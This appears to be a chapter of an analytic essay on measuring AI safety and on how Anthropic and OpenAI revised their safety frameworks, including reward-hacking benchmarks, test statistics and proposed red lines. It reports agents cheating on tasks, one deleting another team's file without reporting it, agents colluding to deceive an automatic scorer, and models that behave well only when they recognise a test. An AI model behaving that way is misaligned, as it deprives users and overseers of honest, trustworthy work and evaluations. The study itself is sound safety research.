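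The figures come from old models. The two tests in the table measure whether people like a model's answers, which is only loosely related to harm. By 2026, much of the testing had shifted to how models behave as agents, including how often they cheat.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

In December 2026 the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, began publishing the results of 17 safety benchmarks. One of them measures how often agents doing ordinary work engage in reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to get a good score.

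*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of whether AI agents cheat, with 25 scenarios in 11 environments and five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in storage shared by several teams of programmers. One agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Among 20 models, scores ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9%.

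Capability may explain part of this, since newer models often did better than older ones from the same company. Claude Opus 5, for instance, had scored 14.1%. But the companies rank differently on different hazards. Google's newest models trailed OpenAI's and Anthropic's on cheating, yet were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. If both tests mostly measured one general ability, the rankings should be more similar. Repeating Ren and colleagues' calculation on all 20 models would test this properly.

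GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 0.8% is good evidence that it rarely cheats on tasks like these 25. The gap between its score and Gemini 3.8 Flash's is far too wide to be luck. Smaller gaps are less reliable. For example, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and its upper end nearly reaches Gemini 4 Neon's score.

The score doesn't measure how much damage the cheating does. Deleting another team's file and leaking a hospital's records would each count as one run. UK AISI warned that the consequences could grow as models become more capable, even if the rate of cheating stays the same (The Decoder, *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*). Testers also miss some cheating. UK AISI uses a language model to review what each agent did, and calls the resulting rates lower bounds. NIST similarly says its figures show what its tool detected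 and are not an absolute claim about any model.

An agent's surroundings can matter even more. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 pre-registered experiments on six frontier models, with 20,111 agents in total. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A company that runs hundreds of agents together therefore can't rely on a cheating rate measured by testing agents individually.

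Who runs the tracker also matters. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it sells private tests to AI developers. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, is also the OpenAI director who defended OpenAI's safety record at the Musk trial, and OpenAI's model ranked first. Nothing suggests that these ties affected the scores, but outsiders can't rerun the test to find out, because Gray Swan keeps the test items private so they don't end up in training data. Publishing the items would let people check them but would soon spoil the test. Letting an independent group inspect them in confidence would avoid both problems.

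### What a clean record proves

A developer might reasonably think that a model that never fails a test is safe. How much a clean record proves depends on the number of trials. Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of the tasks it will meet, and testers pick *n* of those tasks at random. The chance that they see no failures at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A clean result can never show that *p* is zero, but it can rule out values of *p* that would have made it very unlikely. By convention, people draw the line where a clean result had only a 5% chance:

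(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small values of *p* this gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. So 3,000 trials without a failure support the claim that the rate is below 0.1%, and supporting a claim of "below one in a million" takes about three million. A single failure in 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

Whether 0.1% is low enough depends on how many people use the model. If they made 100 million requests a day like those in the test, a 0.1% failure rate would mean 100,000 failures a day.

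The rule assumes that trials are independent, but repeats of the same scenario are not. Suppose an agent never cheats in 125 runs, five on each of 25 scenarios. If the runs were independent, the upper bound on its cheating rate would be 2.4%. But if the agent tends to do the same thing each time it meets a scenario, the runs amount to only 25 independent trials, and the bound is about 12%.

The trials must also be representative of the tasks users will give the model. Khlaaf points out that hardware such as a valve wears out more or less at random, whereas a software bug causes a failure every time the right conditions occur, until somebody changes the design. She concludes that counting random failures is the wrong way to measure software safety. Given this objection, the 3/*n* rule works only if testers choose the tasks at random. Its bound then applies to the mix of tasks they sampled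 from, and no longer holds when users start doing something else. This is one reason Khlaaf wants developers to state the conditions a safety claim depends on, which she calls an "operational design domain".

Attackers don't pick their requests at random. In a public competition that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break the safeguards on various models, and 157,308 of the attempts worked. Attempts on the most resistant model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, succeeded 0.3% of the time. At that rate, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so they may need fewer attempts.

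### Models that recognise tests

The rule fails more seriously if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in those. Out of 3,000 clean trials, only about 30 show how it behaves when it treats the task as real, so the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 10%. Getting the bound back to 0.1% would take 300,000 trials, and no number would be enough if the model recognised every test.

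Testers don't know what share of tests a model recognises, because it may not mention this in its written reasoning. OpenAI reported more signs than before that GPT-6.2 Astra knew when it was being evaluated, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were also plainly treating their task as a test, though they weren't behaving well for show. Faisal recounts that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

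Recognising a test doesn't bias the results if the model would have acted the same way anyway. Testers can investigate this by running a more realistic and a less realistic version of the same task. If the model behaves worse in the more realistic version, its good behaviour in the other is little evidence that it is safe. Behaving the same in both is mildly reassuring, though the model may have recognised both as tests.

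### How other industries set the limit

A failure rate can't show whether a system is safe until someone decides how much failure is tolerable. For nuclear power, Starr (1981), in *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, proposed an upper limit of about a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year for each person, roughly the level people accept in everyday life, and a design target of 1 in 100 million. (The abstract equates the target with 0.1 deaths a year per million people, but it is 0.01.) The wide gap between the two figures allowed for the possibility that the engineers' estimates were wrong.

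Nobody could confirm a risk of 1 in 100 million by running reactors and counting deaths, so Starr relied on probabilistic analysis of the design. Engineers estimate how often each part fails, then calculate how often enough parts would fail together to cause an accident. If an accident requires three independent safeguards to fail, and each fails once in 100 demands, the chance of an accident is one in a million per demand. AI developers can't yet do this with much confidence. They have no failure rates for the parts of a model, and their safeguards may not be independent, since a prompt that gets a model to produce harmful output could also keep a second model from flagging it.

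Organisations have set very different limits on the risk of death. Water Power Magazine's *Tolerable loss of life criteria from various organisations* lists 1 in a million a year for American nuclear facilities, 1 in 10,000 for large industrial plants in Britain and 1 in 1,000 for dam failures in Canada. The figures may not be strictly comparable, but engineers can design to each of them.

Engineers rate individual safety functions, such as an emergency shutdown, by Safety Integrity Level. Khlaaf and Myers West give the failure rates for each level, and the 3/*n* rule gives the number of failure-free trials needed to support the highest rate each level allows.

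| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Clean trials needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 30,000 |

In Gray Swan's tests, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons got past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards 1.4% of the time and Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7% of the time. Both rates would fall in the SIL 1 range. The comparison is rough because shutdown valves don't face deliberate attacks like Gray Swan's. But a chemical plant that needed SIL 3 couldn't use a component that failed this often.

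AI has no agreed equivalent of Starr's figures, and Khlaaf and Myers West blame legislatures and international bodies for this. The companies' frameworks contain thresholds, but these mostly describe what a model can do rather than how many deaths would be too many.

Choosing the unit would also be hard. Starr was thinking mainly of people who live near a power station. If regulators applied a yearly death risk of 1 in 10,000 to a product with a billion users, they would accept 100,000 deaths a year. Specialists therefore distinguish individual risk, which is one person's yearly chance of dying, from societal risk, which is the chance of an event that kills many people. A limit on AI would need both, and the second is harder to estimate because AI has never caused such an event.

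Some people would call an AI system safe enough if it does no worse than the average person in the same job. Khlaaf and Myers West reject this standard for military uses because AI systems fail in unpredictable ways that people don't. They're right that an average can hide a dangerous pattern. A faulty model can make the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, while a tired doctor's mistake is limited to one hospital. Still, how often doctors make mistakes is relevant to whether a hospital should use the model.

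### Building a safety case

A safety case brings the limit, the tests and the conditions of use together in one argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular purpose. Regulators in some industries require one before they approve a system. An invented case for a tool that writes up medical consultations might look like this:

| Part | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 notes enter a patient's record with an invented treatment |
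| Context | Version 4 of the tool, used for adult patients in English-speaking general practice, with a doctor approving each note |
| Argument | The tool invents a treatment in fewer than 1 in 1,000 notes, and doctors miss fewer than 1 in 10 of those |
| Evidence | 3,000 notes chosen at random contained no invented treatments, and doctors caught all 30 that testers had planted |

The 3/*n* rule gives upper bounds of 0.1% for the tool and 10% for the doctors, and multiplying them gives 1 in 10,000. Each bound is 95% certain, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 10%.

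The context matters as much as the figures, because half of the argument is about the doctors who approve the notes. A hospital that let the tool file notes without a doctor's approval could no longer rely on that argument, even though the software would be the same.

People who write a safety case naturally look for evidence that supports it. Engineers counter this by writing down "defeaters", which are specific doubts that would undermine the case if they were true. The example has at least four:

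- The 3,000 notes came from quiet consulting rooms, and the tool may do worse with background noise or strong accents.
- The doctors knew that testers were watching, so they read more carefully than usual. This is the human version of a model recognising a test.
- The planted errors were obvious, while the tool's own inventions are plausible and therefore easier to miss. In that case the doctors' miss rate is too low and the multiplication is wrong.
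- The supplier has since updated the model.

The developer has to answer each doubt with evidence or narrow the claim. For the third doubt, testers could collect treatments that earlier versions of the tool actually invented and count how many the doctors catch. Even a case that withstands all four doubts does not settle whether 1 in 10,000 is tolerable, since a health service that files ten million notes a year could record up to 1,000 false treatments in that time.

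Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI developers of using the term "safety case" for something weaker, as part of what they call safety revisionism. Google DeepMind's framework described setting a robustness target on the basis of a safety case. Khlaaf and Myers West object that this gets the order wrong, because society sets the limit first and the safety case then has to show that the system meets it. They also criticise developers' proposals for safety cases built on claims such as that a model won't "cause large-scale catastrophe", because the proposals give no figure and don't define "catastrophe". They accept using the same format of claims, arguments and evidence for general reasoning, but would call the result an assurance case.

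A developer could reply that some of the most important claims, such as that a model won't undermine its operators' controls, have no record of failures to draw on and have to be based on tests of what the model can do. Even without a number, a written argument exposes its assumptions, so critics can challenge a particular step instead of having only the company's word.

This argument supports writing such documents, but it does little to defend the vague claims in them. A developer who can't estimate the probability that an agent will "undermine our safety measures" can still say what would count as doing so, such as switching off its own monitoring, and how many realistic trials testers ran to look for it.

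## Have companies kept to the criteria they set in advance?

A developer can say exactly which result would count as dangerous, then change its mind when it gets that result. Medical researchers face the same temptation and guard against it with pre-registration. Before they know a trial's results, they record in a public registry what they will measure and what would count as success.

### What pre-registration does in medicine

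Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers measure 20 unrelated things about the patients who take it. If each has a 5% chance of seeming to improve by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Researchers who choose which result to report after seeing them all can therefore usually report an improvement, while those who registered a single main outcome in advance have only a 5% chance of doing so.

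Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US government's heart institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

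Because the two groups don't overlap, anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the fall, and Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused it. They thought stronger comparison treatments were an unlikely explanation, because researchers used a placebo about as often in both periods (60% and 64% of trials). But ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for new treatments to add, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials.

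Their best evidence comes from the later group. In 12 of its 25 registered trials, researchers found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main one. If they could have chosen their main outcome afterwards, about half of the trials might have counted as successes, close to the earlier rate. The later group's 8% success rate is also lower than we should expect from honest large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covered 120 very large trials, and 33 of them (28%) favoured the treatment on the main outcome.

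### How a safety framework copies the method

A frontier safety framework has similar parts to a registered trial.

| Part | In a heart trial | In a frontier safety framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | Fewer deaths than luck would explain | The model can significantly help a science graduate make a known biological weapon |
| Test | Count the deaths in each group | Expert trials and automated tests of virology skills |
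| Required response | None | Filters on the model's answers, and protection against theft of the model |
| Consequence | The researchers can't claim that the drug works | The company doesn't release the model, or stops training it, until the safeguards are ready |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development.

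What the frameworks usually lack is whatever would make such an undertaking hard to escape:

- **A fixed version.** Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Anthropic publishes the old versions and a log of changes, so it doesn't alter the policy secretly, but it can alter it at any time.
- **An independent judge.** Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and a senior employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. An outside firm checks about once a year whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether it reached the right conclusions. At OpenAI, a group of the company's own leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs.
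- **A cost for changing it.** Anthropic's board has to approve a change, but the company pays no penalty beyond any damage to its reputation. Both companies have written separate documents to cover their legal duties, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, and can still rewrite the voluntary ones.

Some criteria also turn out to be worded too loosely to test, such as OpenAI's promise to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research.

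### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind. It grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs, and required higher levels for more capable models. The 2023 policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the models advance faster than the safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

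The commitment always had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through the policy's versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. From October 2024 it could do so if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the commitment was binding.

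After the policy's first year, Anthropic listed four ways in which it had fallen short. It had finished one round of tests three days late and replaced some of the tasks that the policy specified. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. In one area, the tests weren't designed to show that a model would stay below the threshold if it were scaled up sixfold. Anthropic thought that none of this had made its models much more dangerous, and it deserves credit for publishing failures that outsiders would probably never have found. But it loosened two of the rules it had broken in the October 2024 version, doubling the interval between tests to six months and dropping the fixed sixfold margin.

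Anthropic said it made both changes because testing every three months had forced its staff to rush and because nobody could yet reliably predict how much a model would gain from scaling. In the same version, it stopped naming the tests in advance and committed instead to arguing, for each model, that the model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. This may well produce better assessments, because a fixed test can miss a new danger or set off a false alarm. But it also gives up the part of pre-registration that stops people from choosing the measure that suits them.

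On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to prevent model theft. The standard had required protection against all employees except the most sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. The revised standard did not require protection against any sophisticated insider, or against anyone else inside the company whom a state had compromised. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

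Anthropic argued that the danger from biological weapons comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It said these people are more likely to trick the model than to steal it, and that few employees could steal it anyway. That may be right, but Anthropic had already decided in October 2024 which attackers the standard covered. It changed that decision just before it had to meet the standard, and when it explained the change in 2025, it cited no evidence it had learned since the original decision.

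### The 2026 rewriting

Anthropic dropped the pause commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains that the company had promised to keep its own models' risk acceptable whatever other developers did. The policy argues that if Anthropic paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The company admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen". In effect, it had moved from Mara's fixed limit on risk to Tom's comparison with a rival.

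In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also justified the change by saying that governments had been slow to act and that one company might not be able to meet the higher safety levels alone. For instance, researchers at RAND had concluded that security strong enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic also described a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory study, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.

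The stricter safeguards became recommendations to the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to delay a model if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all competitors with similar models have strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker. Both promises cover only models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic also has to decide whether either situation has arisen, and it expects that it will often lack the information to do so.

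In exchange, the company now publishes a list of safety goals, which it calls non-binding, and a Risk Report every three to six months. It has promised to acknowledge in these reports when a model poses a significant risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. This is an improvement, because a company that relies on Tom's argument should have to state the total risk as well as the comparison with other companies.

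Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Williams and Freund also reacted badly at first but came to a more favourable view. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also accepted that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would be so expensive.

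That incentive was a problem, but it is a better reason to have someone else judge whether a model has crossed the threshold than to remove the consequence. Without the consequence, the company's verdict is more honest only because less depends on it. Williams and Freund pointed out that an actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments. A report in which the company admits a high risk but defends the release won't have the same effect. They also complained that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports.

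Whether Anthropic broke its word depends partly on what "commitment" means. Anthropic withdrew the promise before the situation it covered arose, so on a literal reading it didn't break it. But people relied on the promise as evidence of what Anthropic would do when stopping became expensive, and it was never good evidence of that if the company was free to withdraw it at that point.

The rewriting also removed a threshold that Anthropic was struggling to apply. If a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, the old policy required Anthropic to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached this point, but said that ruling it out was getting harder and was "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic removed the threshold two weeks later, and the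 nearest replacement covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage. Anthropic thinks several of its past models would meet the new threshold, so it is easier to reach, but the company's only firm obligation under it is to describe the risk and its precautions in its reports.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI had written its own exception for responding to competitors ten months earlier, when it revised the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It announced that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, say publicly that it was making an adjustment, judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

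The reasoning is that a safeguard achieves little if anyone who wants dangerous help can get it from another company's model. If a rival's chatbot already gives full instructions for making a poison, a refusal from ChatGPT probably won't save many lives. A second source can still matter, because a criminal may get stuck with the first model and succeed with the second, or may get from each model what the other lacks.

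Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and named Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, among those who responded to the new framework. The clause's main weakness is that the least careful company could set the standard for everyone. Suppose OpenAI stops 99% of dangerous requests and a rival stops 50%. OpenAI could reduce its figure to 60% and still be more protective than the rival. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI would decide whether it had met that condition. The requirement to announce an adjustment is the most useful part of the clause, because outsiders would at least know that the standard had changed.

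OpenAI wasn't the first to make its safeguards depend on its rivals, since Anthropic's October 2024 footnote had allowed much the same thing. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted online, argues more broadly that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", partly because OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how it would respond to a model with Critical capabilities, the highest threshold.

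### How Anthropic judged its 2026 models on biological weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can stand in for the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. In June 2026 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 recorded the company's verdict that the model met CB-1 but not CB-2. (The two names refer to one model. Fable has extra safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for vetted users.)

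Before judging, Anthropic had set marks for what it would consider a notable score on its automated tests.

| Test | Threshold it bears on | Mark | Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two long virology tasks | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.77 and 0.91 |
| Virology questions with images | CB-1 | Experts' average, 0.221 | 0.56 |
| Evading the screening of DNA orders | CB-1 | Success for all 10 pathogens | 2 of 10 |
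| Modelling and designing RNA sequences | CB-2 | Above three-quarters of human participants | Passed |
| Predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble | CB-2 | Better than a specialised model | Passed |

The results for CB-1 were mixed, but Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as over the threshold because it had no compelling evidence that the model was under it. The model reached both marks for CB-2, but Anthropic treated it as under that threshold. The company had also set a higher mark for the RNA test, an average above the best of 57 human participants, and didn't report that Mythos 5 had reached it. But Anthropic describes the CB-2 tests as "necessary but insufficient" signs of danger, so no score on them would have required it to conclude that the model had crossed the threshold.

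The strongest evidence for crossing the threshold came from an exercise in which six two-person teams, each a biologist and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an invented crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that the teams' plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

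This looks like what CB-2 describes, since the model seemed to make up for missing expertise. But if all six teams were equally good, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. All the teams used the model, so the exercise can't show how far ahead the specialists would have been without it.

Anthropic relied on expert opinion to argue that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold. Reviewers found that the model seldom had original ideas, proposed needlessly complicated designs and carried out plans despite noticing flaws in them. Anthropic added that, in its experience, AI usually does worse in real work than in tests. It also couldn't check whether the model's biological designs would work in practice. Measurements showed that the model was close to the threshold, and Anthropic relied on judgement to place it below. The company called this "a much less clear and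 obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

The judgement may have been right, but the default had changed since October 2024, when Anthropic committed to showing that its models were sufficiently far from each threshold. It now placed Mythos 5 "near the border" of CB-2, and a model that close would be hard to describe as sufficiently far from the threshold.

Anthropic had also changed the wording of CB-2 on 26 May, two weeks before the release. Under the February version, a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help threat actors", such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, to make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The May version was harder to meet because the model had to replace scarce experts, but easier in that the weapon needed to be only about as destructive as COVID-19. Anthropic said the new version would "better track the threat model of concern".

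The February version's wording about help would have been difficult to meet, because Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic could still have argued that the model didn't help with anything far worse than COVID-19. It had several panels of experts test the model before release and had probably seen some of their results by 26 May.

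A verdict that the model had crossed CB-2 probably wouldn't have stopped the release. Anthropic's own plan for such a model was to extend its ASL-3 protections to more uses and warn policymakers about the most likely threats. It already blocked almost all biology questions to Fable 5. But the verdict would have drawn attention to a gap in security. Anthropic recommends that the industry be able to protect such models against even well-resourced attackers, but it thought a determined state would have "a significant chance" of getting at Mythos 5's biological abilities, for example by stealing the model.

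*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August because they had stopped too much harmless work. The company kept the blocks on subjects such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic had said at the launch in June that the filters were deliberately broad and that it would make them more precise, which makes the change less suspicious.

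Anthropic reached the same verdict on later models. It judged Claude Opus 5 to be over CB-1 but not CB-2 in July, and Mythos 5.1 likewise in September, though "with some uncertainty". In November it judged Mythos 5.2 to be below CB-2 too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

### Scoring companies against their promises

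In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect them from theft and report what they can and can't do. Eight more companies signed in September. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) uses a detailed rubric based on the commitments to score what each company had made public.

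OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies scored lowest on protecting their models' weights, where 11 of the 16 that had signed by then scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. A company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it scores zero, and one with a well-written policy that its staff ignore can score well. OpenAI's first place is therefore good evidence that it publishes more than its competitors, but weaker evidence that it is safer. Public documents wouldn't have shown a case like the test of GPT-4 in India, which journalists and a trial revealed years later.

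The scope of the commitments also made them hard to score. In July 2023 they covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Under a literal reading, a company whose models were always slightly behind the best could ignore all eight commitments without breaking any. In September the White House changed the comparison to the company's own most advanced model. Anyone scoring the companies has to choose between the literal promise and what the public probably thought it meant.

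### When is a change justified?

The main defence of revising a framework is that people who write criteria early will get some of them wrong. Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, when language models did little more than chat. It required stronger safeguards for any model that showed some ability to copy itself and survive without help. A year later the company decided that such abilities didn't need those safeguards at the levels it had first considered, and that reaching the threshold should lead to further testing instead. If that was correct, keeping the old rule would have wasted effort that could have gone into more serious dangers.

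The defence works less well for the pause commitment. Anthropic still recommends the stricter standards for the whole industry, so it evidently doesn't think they overstated the danger. It dropped its unconditional promise because keeping it might hurt the company too much if others didn't do the same. That can be a good reason, but it concerns how much the company will give up for safety, which Anthropic couldn't have settled by learning more about biology or computer security.

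Medical researchers are also allowed to change their plans, for instance if a measurement turns out to be unreliable, but they are expected to do it before they see the results and to keep a record of the earlier plan. A change to a safety framework is easier to trust if it meets similar conditions: the company makes it before it can guess how the next model will do, bases it on evidence it didn't have when it wrote the rule, and reports how the model would have done under the old rule. Readers can check several of Anthropic's changes against these conditions because the company published dates and explanations for them.

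| Change | Effect | Timing | Anthropic's reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024: six months between tests instead of three | Looser | After it missed a deadline by three days | Frequent testing had led to rushed work |
| May 2025: more insiders excluded from the security standard | Looser | Eight days before the first release under that standard | Theft by insiders adds little to the risk |
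| February 2026: no general commitment to pause | Looser | Before a pause was needed | Rivals might not pause |
| May 2026: new wording for CB-2 | Mixed | Two weeks before the Mythos 5 verdict | A better description of the threat |

The October 2024 change is the easiest to defend, because Anthropic had a year's experience of the old interval and the delay was trivial. The two changes made in May are the hardest to defend, because both came just before a release they affected. This doesn't show that Anthropic acted in bad faith. People preparing a release look closely at the rules, so they are likely to notice a badly written one then, but that is also when they most want the rules to be easy to meet.

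At least one revision has increased oversight of the company. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its public purpose, the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report. If the Trust used this power before a release, it could ask the reviewers to apply the old wording of the criteria as well as the new.

Anthropic could also deal with most of the suspicion itself by applying each change only to models that it starts testing afterwards, except for urgent changes that make the rules stricter. If it had done this in May 2026, it would have judged Mythos 5 by the February wording. It could then have explained why it thought that wording was wrong, and readers could have compared the explanation with the result.

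## Can red lines and outside checks settle a safety dispute?

Anthropic and OpenAI could loosen their safety frameworks because they had written the rules themselves. Supporters of red lines want governments to agree on some limits that no company can loosen.

A red line forbids an action outright, whereas a developer whose model reaches a threshold in those frameworks can carry on after adding the required safeguards. Someone who crosses a red line cannot justify it by pointing to large benefits, good safeguards or a rival that was worse. People have to argue about tolerable risk beforehand, when they draw the line.

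To work, a red line needs a description of the forbidden act, a way to detect it, a judge and a consequence. A speed limit has all four: a number on a sign, a camera, a court and a fine. If the sign read only "Drive safely", the camera would have no limit to check speeds against, and every driver could argue in court that they had complied.

### The lines that scientists have proposed

In September 2025 the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, two non-profits, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) at the United Nations. It urges governments to agree on international red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's chief information security officer Jason Clinton, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety.

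The organisers give examples of possible lines but don't endorse any of them, and they leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. That made it easier for people who disagree to sign. It also means Pachocki and Kokotajlo have agreed that there should be lines without agreeing where, which is close to the merely verbal agreement that Chalmers's method can expose. A month before the deadline, Burnham was still calling on countries to agree to the very general line that humans must keep control of AI.

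The organisers define a red line as a ban on something too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances". They cite OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as an early example, because OpenAI would halt development of a model with critical hacking abilities until it had specified good enough safeguards. But this is a threshold rather than a ban, since development can resume once OpenAI has specified those safeguards.

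Earlier proposals were more specific. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed that no AI system should:

- be capable of copying or improving itself unless a person explicitly approves this and helps with it
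- act to "unduly" increase its power and influence
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines

The ban on misleading regulators protects the tests for the other red lines. The ban on power-seeking is the weakest because it relies on the word "unduly", which gives a judge nothing to measure. The scientists put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show that their systems won't cross the lines.

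Six months later, in Venice, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) added "early-warning thresholds", capability levels suggesting that a model may be close to a red line. A developer whose model passed one would have to submit a safety case, and a state could require independent experts to approve the case before further training or release. This combines the two ideas sensibly, because regulators could adjust the thresholds as they learned more without moving the red lines.

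### Trying two lines on actual and invented cases

The cyberattack line is easy to apply if an agent, without anyone directing it, breaks into a payment company and stops it from trading for a week. The company would notice the attack, see from the logs who did it, and be able to count its losses.

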